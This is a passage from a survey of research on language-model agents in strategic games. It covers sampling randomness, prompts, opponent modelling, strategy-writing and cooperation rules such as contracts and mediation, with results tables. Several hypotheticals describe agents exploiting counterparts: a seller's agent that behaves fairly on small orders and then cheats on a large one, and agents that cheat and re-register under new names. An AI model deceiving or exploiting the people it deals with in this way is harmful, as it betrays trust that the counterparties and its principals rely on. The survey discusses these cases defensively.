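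By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 trained on a large amount of additional material, but not on instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model.

Jang and colleagues also kept the prompt the same while gradually applying the changes from tuning to the base models. Qwen's distance rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. The tuned model's distance was 0.540 in the main comparison, so some of the gap between the base and tuned models there may have come from differences in the prompt.

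Tuning can't fully explain the poor results, because all three base models also did badly on both of the more complicated five-way choices. In one case tuning helped, reducing Llama's distance on the 70:30 choice from 0.15 to 0.02. The tuned and base pairs had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. The OLMo-2 stages also build on one another, so the figures can't show how much damage each stage would do by itself.

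Tuning doesn't seem to remove a model's information about the odds. GPT-4o, a tuned model, was 0.52 away from the stated distributions when it drew answers one at a time, but only 0.03 away when it described the whole distribution in a single reply. Asking it to work through a sampling procedure step by step barely helped, because the procedure needed a random number. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 100, it gave 42 in 78% of replies. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

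Jang and colleagues suggest that training rewards are part of the problem. If each answer is rewarded separately, a model does best by repeating whichever answer scores highest. Games don't automatically fix this, since an opponent that randomises well gives the model no reason to vary its answers. The model needs either an opponent that notices the pattern and punishes it, or a reward for a whole group of answers that depends on how they are spread. They propose the group reward but haven't tested it.

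Their experiments involve no opponent, so they show whether a model can carry out a given mix, not whether it would choose a good one against an opponent. An experimenter could study both together by having each released stage of OLMo-2 play matching pennies against an opponent that had studied its earlier moves. If the opponent's winnings grew from stage to stage, the case that tuning makes agents exploitable would be much stronger. A base model might still lose for other reasons, such as failing to understand the rules, so the experimenter would have to rule those out first.

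## How do prompts, tools and rules change the behaviour?

A company that rents a language model usually can't retrain it, but it can rewrite the model's instructions, add a program that guides the model's choices, or trade only where the rules penalise cheating. Any of these might raise the purchasing agent's average earnings without making the agent harder to exploit, and most experiments have measured only earnings.

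### One line of instruction

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change an agent's choice. In *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B chose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare on 15 small grids. The prompt offered 5 points for a stag hunted with the other player and 1 for a hare, and gave each hunter's distance from the animals. In one printed example, the other hunter was one step from the stag and the answer was "Stag". With the line "You are risk averse" added, the answer for the same grid was "Hare".

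The study's caution index is the number of hares chosen minus the number of stags, divided by 15. One changed choice moves the index by 0.13, so small differences mean little. Without the extra line, Llama was roughly neutral and Mixtral leaned towards hares. Both models became more cautious or bolder when told to.

The models made these choices on still grids with no live partner, so there were no earnings to compare. The prompt doesn't specify what a lone stag hunter gets. If it is nothing, the stag is the better choice whenever the other hunter joins in more than 20% of the time. A model that always takes the hare raises its worst case from 0 to 1 but earns 4 points less per hunt with a reliable partner. The instruction changes how much risk the model accepts and adds no information about the other hunter. A buyer with the same line in its prompt would probably Guard more often in both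 friendly and hostile markets.

Longer character descriptions have less predictable effects. Leon and colleagues ran 160 games between their persona-driven agents and GPT-4.1 mini. Both players cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Trusting and dutiful personas cooperated most consistently, while "analytical" ones were the most likely to exploit the other player. But only two of the 20 personas were analytical, and each persona played only one game per model and temperature, so chance could explain some of these differences. Gemma 3 12B's play also changed with temperature, often resembling win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger at 0.3 and tit for tat at 0.7.

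### Practising against imagined opponents

GPT-4 coordinated better when Akata and colleagues had it predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Thoughts*, built a longer procedure on a similar idea, using Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023. Their main test was Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide eight units among three battlefields, so each has 45 possible allocations. Whoever puts more units on a battlefield wins it, and the player who wins more battlefields scores 1 while the other scores −1.

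When asked directly, Llama spread its choices almost evenly over all 45, with a slight preference for poor ones that left battlefields empty. An agent that chose evenly would lose about 0.31 a game to an opponent that always placed three, three and two units. To improve on this, one version of the procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a mix of allocations, called level 0.
2. Pick an earlier level at random and draw an allocation from it. Tell the model that its opponent will probably play this, and record its reply as a candidate. Repeat until there are several candidates.
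3. Have an ordinary program play every candidate against a sample of allocations from all earlier levels, and note which candidate earns the most.
4. Repeat step 3 with fresh samples. A candidate that comes first in 30% of the samples gets a probability of 30% in the next level's mix.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new level included. After the last level, draw the agent's action from the final mix.

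A program can make the last draw, so the model never has to randomise by itself.

A simpler version replies only to the latest level, and it cycles. In Blotto, the allocation (4, 4, 0) loses to (5, 0, 3), which loses to (1, 3, 4), which loses to (4, 4, 0). A third version keeps a growing list of allocations. A solver computes an equilibrium for the game restricted to that list, the model suggests replies to that equilibrium, and the most common reply is added to the list.

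These are the exploitability scores that Kempinski and colleagues report. Payoffs differ between the games, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Reply to the latest level | Reply to all levels | Solver with a growing list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 1 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Ordering four tennis players against a rival team | 1 | 0.09 | 0.6 |
| Auction in which losers also pay their bids | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.059 |

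In each of these games, at least one version became less exploitable than Llama prompted directly. But no version was best in every game, and the improvement in Blotto was probably modest because Llama's near-random play was already hard to exploit. The versions also ranked differently on average payoff than on exploitability. The version that replied only to the latest level had the highest single payoff in Blotto, although an informed opponent could beat it every time. In the auction, the least exploitable version only tied with direct prompting on payoff.

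Kempinski and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the solver version reaches equilibrium if the model has some chance of suggesting each action, because the list of suggested actions eventually contains every action. A program that suggested actions at random would also reach equilibrium, so the model can at most speed up the search.

All three versions need the full rules and payoffs. The same model plays the imagined opponents in the same known game, so a buyer using the procedure would have to be told what the seller wants.

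### Writing the strategy as a program

A model can also write down its whole strategy before play begins. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, had ChatGPT-4o describe strategies for 1,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and then turn them into Python programs. They asked for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each for every style of prompt. The plain style explained the game. Another had the model criticise and rewrite its first attempt, and a third began with a realistic scenario such as a trade negotiation. The programs then played one another, with these average payoffs per round:

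| Prompt style | Cooperative against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Aggressive against aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.00 | 1.55 | 2.09 | 1.81 |
| Criticise and rewrite | 2.99 | 2.53 | 2.57 | 2.20 |
| Scenario first | 2.82 | 2.08 | 2.29 | 1.65 |

The wording of a prompt can change whether an aggressive program does better than a cooperative one. With the plain prompt, a user who expected an aggressive opponent did better with an aggressive program, but with either of the other two prompt styles, a cooperative program earned more against both aggressive and cooperative opponents.

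Cooperative programs lost 1.45 a round by meeting an aggressive program, and rewriting reduced this loss to 0.46. Willis and colleagues say the aggressive programs did better because they cooperated more, which would also explain most of the reduction. The cooperative programs may therefore be no better at defending themselves. None of the opponents searched for weaknesses, so the results don't show how exploitable the programs are.

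A company could run that search itself before using the program. The search is much harder to run on a model that chooses one move at a time. A program can also call a random-number generator, the tool that nearly solved the simpler of Foster's two tests. But a seller that obtained the code could study it just as thoroughly as the company could.

### Keeping several explanations of the counterpart

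The procedures so far settle on a strategy before meeting the opponent. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, describe a framework called Reflective Hypothetical Mind, in which GPT-4o keeps revising its guesses about the opponent during play. A guess might be that the opponent counters the agent's last move. Each round, the three best guesses each predict the next move, and the agent updates a guess's score *V* by

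$$V \leftarrow V + 0.3\,(r - V)$$

where *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent trusts a guess once its score reaches 0.7. If a guess starts at 0, this takes four correct predictions in a row. One mistake lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, and two more correct predictions are enough to restore trust.

If no guess reaches 0.7, the agent acts on the newest one, which may have almost no evidence to support it. A safer default would be the worst-case strategy that *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes for an agent that has rejected its model. Restoring trust quickly is also risky when some deals are much larger than others. A seller's agent could fill four small orders fairly, cheat on a large fifth one, then win back the buyer's trust with three more small orders.

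Liu and colleagues compared the framework with plain GPT-4o and with an earlier version that makes guesses but doesn't reflect on its results. The framework had the highest average score in rock-paper-scissors and Blotto. It also had the highest average score against most opponents in a game where two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options. In the prisoner's dilemma, plain GPT-4o did better against three of the six opponents. Each result is an average of only five runs.

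The earlier version got stuck in mutual defection with a tit-for-tat player, while the new one returned to cooperation. The reason is unclear, but GPT-4o's written reasoning probably contributed more than the reflection formula. The formula compares the agent's payoff with the best payoff available against the opponent's actual move, so in the prisoner's dilemma it counts every act of cooperation as a mistake.

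The opponents were fixed programs or models with a set personality, and Liu and colleagues did not measure how easily the agents could be exploited. In rock-paper-scissors, agents may well have become more exploitable as their scores rose, because an agent that settles on paper to beat a rock player is easy to predict.

### When the partner isn't on the list

*Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (Bills, Blaylock and Archibald, 2024) directly tests what happens when an agent has no correct model of its partner. It uses Codenames, a game in which one player gives one-word clues to help a partner pick the right words from a board. Both want to win, so the agent is unsure only about how its partner understands and uses words, except that a guesser also doesn't know which words are right.

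The agent considers four possible types of partner, each with a different *word embedding*, a table of numbers that places words with related meanings close together. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule after each move. One version also assumes some noise, meaning that a partner's reading of a word can differ slightly at random from its embedding, so that no move rules out every type. The table shows the share of games won, with 500 games per pair of players. The fixed agent in each comparison appears to be the best of four for that partner, which makes it a demanding benchmark.

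| Agent | Partner on the list | Partner not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Clue-giver, best fixed | 92.6% | 71.8% |
| Clue-giver, Bayesian without noise | 96.0% | 76.1% |
| Clue-giver, Bayesian with noise | 86.0% | 87.2% |
| Guesser, best fixed | 92.6% | 70.6% |
| Guesser, best Bayesian | 97.5% | 53.4% |

When the clue-giver assumed noise, it scored 10 points lower if the list was right and 11 points higher if the list was wrong. A designer who doubts the list should therefore allow for some error in every type on it.

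The guesser did much worse with unfamiliar partners. Bills and colleagues suggest it learns more slowly because a clue carries information about both the board and the clue-giver. The purchasing agent may have the same difficulty, since a high price could mean the seller is hostile or just that the parts are expensive to make. These results are win rates with cooperative partners, so they don't show how the agents would cope with one that wanted to mislead them.

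Driving is closer to the case of hidden objectives. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that gives every other driver a set of possible types, such as going straight or turning left, or aggressive or conservative, each with its own penalties. The planner estimates the probability of each type from how the cars have moved, then chooses the path with the lowest average penalty, given what each type would do in equilibrium. Suppose braking has a penalty of 2, and driving on has a penalty of 20 if an oncoming car turns across the road and zero otherwise. The planner should brake if it estimates the chance of a turn is above 10%.

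If a driver intends something that isn't on the list, such as a U-turn, the average gives that intention no weight. The method also assumes that all drivers share the same probabilities, which is Harsanyi's condition of shared odds. Huang and colleagues justify this by noting that everyone can see the same past movements. Buyers and sellers usually negotiate in private, so they have no such common record. Huang and colleagues' main claims are that the planner is fast and can handle many agents, and neither shows whether an aggressive driver could force it to give way.

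### Changing the rules of the interaction

A different approach is to change what the counterpart gains by cheating. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested four kinds of rule:

- Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under *reputation*, players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version adds the records of that partner's earlier partners.
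- Under *mediation*, players can let a third party choose for them, following a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- Under a *contract*, players agree on payments between them that depend on what each one does.

In the last two, each model proposes a plan or contract, and the models vote on which to use.

The effect of each rule is easiest to see in the study's prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the game is repeated, a player whose partner will never forgive a defection expects 10 points from always cooperating and 7 from defecting at once. A mediator could cooperate if both players delegate their moves to it and defect if only one does, so that delegating never earns less than defecting. A contract could make a lone defector pay the other player 2 points, so that cooperating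 always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of rule can support cooperation in equilibrium, but everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium. They prompted six models to maximise their own points and tested them in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player shared pool, a trust game in which one player invests and the other can keep the returns, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name prices and the player with the lower price earns a bonus. They ran each match-up three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

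In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, averaged over the four games.

| Rule | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 | −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
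| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

Without any of these rules, all the models except GPT-4o nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games, and the others took advantage of it, so it earned less than it would have if everyone had defected.

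Contracts raised the average payoff the most but divided the gains unequally. Gemini without reasoning earned more than the full-cooperation payoff, while Claude earned only about half that payoff. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A rule that helps the group can therefore leave one member easy to exploit, and the study doesn't measure how much a determined opponent could take.

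Mediation failed mainly when a model didn't use it, and GPT-4o and Qwen often declined to delegate. In some cases GPT-4o identified an action that could not do worse than the alternatives, but then randomised its choice to "stay unpredictable", which could lower its payoff but not raise it.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average rose to between 0.99 and 1.00 under repetition, mediation and contracts, and fell to 0.02 with no rule. They could not run this test for reputation. The result is encouraging, but the simulated population could include only these six models. A new opponent trained against the surviving models would be a harder test, as KataGo's defeats showed.

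### Which rules work when objectives are hidden?

The models in *CoopEval* knew everyone's payoffs, so the study tests uncertainty about policies. Some of the rules should still protect a buyer that doesn't know what the seller wants. Suppose a contract obliges the seller to pay the buyer 2 if the seller's agent uses the disclosed budget to raise the price. Share is then worth 4 with a friendly seller and 0 + 2 = 2 with a hostile one, while Guard is worth 2 in both cases. Share is therefore at least as good as Guard, whatever the buyer believes about the seller.

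The buyer needs to know only its own loss to set the compensation. A hostile seller that gains more than 2 by cheating may still cheat, but the buyer ends up no worse off than if it had Guarded. If the seller refuses to sign, the buyer can Guard. A breach is hard to prove, because the seller could claim that it raised the price for some other reason.

The mediator described above also guarantees a player who delegates a payoff of at least 1, but that player gains from cooperation only if the counterpart wants to delegate too. Repetition encourages cooperation only if the counterpart cares about future deals, and a buyer may not know whether an unfamiliar seller does. Unenforced messages were associated with fewer wars between Chupilkin's models, but they offer even less assurance because they don't change what a hostile agent gains by attacking.

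### Names and track records

Reputation helped least in *CoopEval*, even though it seems well suited to a marketplace full of strangers. One reason may be that a simple record shows that an agent defected but not whether its partner deserved it. The models did worse with the fuller record, which should solve this problem. That may be because they handle long histories poorly. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, summed up a stranger's past in a single score, and models cooperated far more with high scorers. A short rating may therefore work better than a detailed history, although the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this.

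Agents in Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. If agents did the same in a marketplace, a seller's agent would gain by cheating and then registering under a new name. The comparison is confounded, however, because agents lacked a history only in the first round, when everyone was new.

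The study doesn't test this trick, since the simulator always attached the right record to the right agent. A real marketplace would have to verify who is behind each agent and stop sellers from reviewing themselves. It could also require new sellers to leave a deposit larger than the profit from cheating once. An experimenter could test such a system by letting agents buy a new identity at different prices and measuring how often they cheat and leave.

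### Costs and weaknesses

The last column gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation where the evidence comes from *CoopEval*.

| Measure | Main cost | What it must know about the counterpart | How a counterpart could game it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid risk | One sentence | Nothing | Offer slightly more than the safe option | More cautious choices; earnings not measured |
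| Imagined opponents | Many model calls and a simulator | Its options and payoffs | Train against the finished strategy | Exploitability fell in the best versions |
| Strategy as a program | Writing and testing the code | The game's payoffs | Obtain the code and compute a reply | Higher average scores with some prompts |
| Several explanations | Extra computing every round | Roughly which types are possible | Behave well until a large order | Higher scores; mixed results with unlisted partners |
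| Repetition | A lasting relationship | Whether it values future deals | Cheat when it plans to leave | 7% to 59% |
| Reputation | Reliable shared records | Its true identity and record | Change its name or fake reviews | 7% to 23–32% |
| Mediation | A trusted third party | Nothing for the guarantee | Propose a biased plan | 7% to 70% |
| Contract | Proof and enforcement | Nothing for the compensation | Propose lopsided terms or hide a breach | 7% to 80% |

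For a large one-off order from an unknown seller, a contract is the most promising of these because it improves the buyer's worst possible outcome without requiring the buyer to predict what the seller will do. On a small order, enforcing the contract could cost more than the 2 points at stake. In that case, the buyer would do better to Guard, or to split the order and disclose its budget only after the seller delivers the first part.
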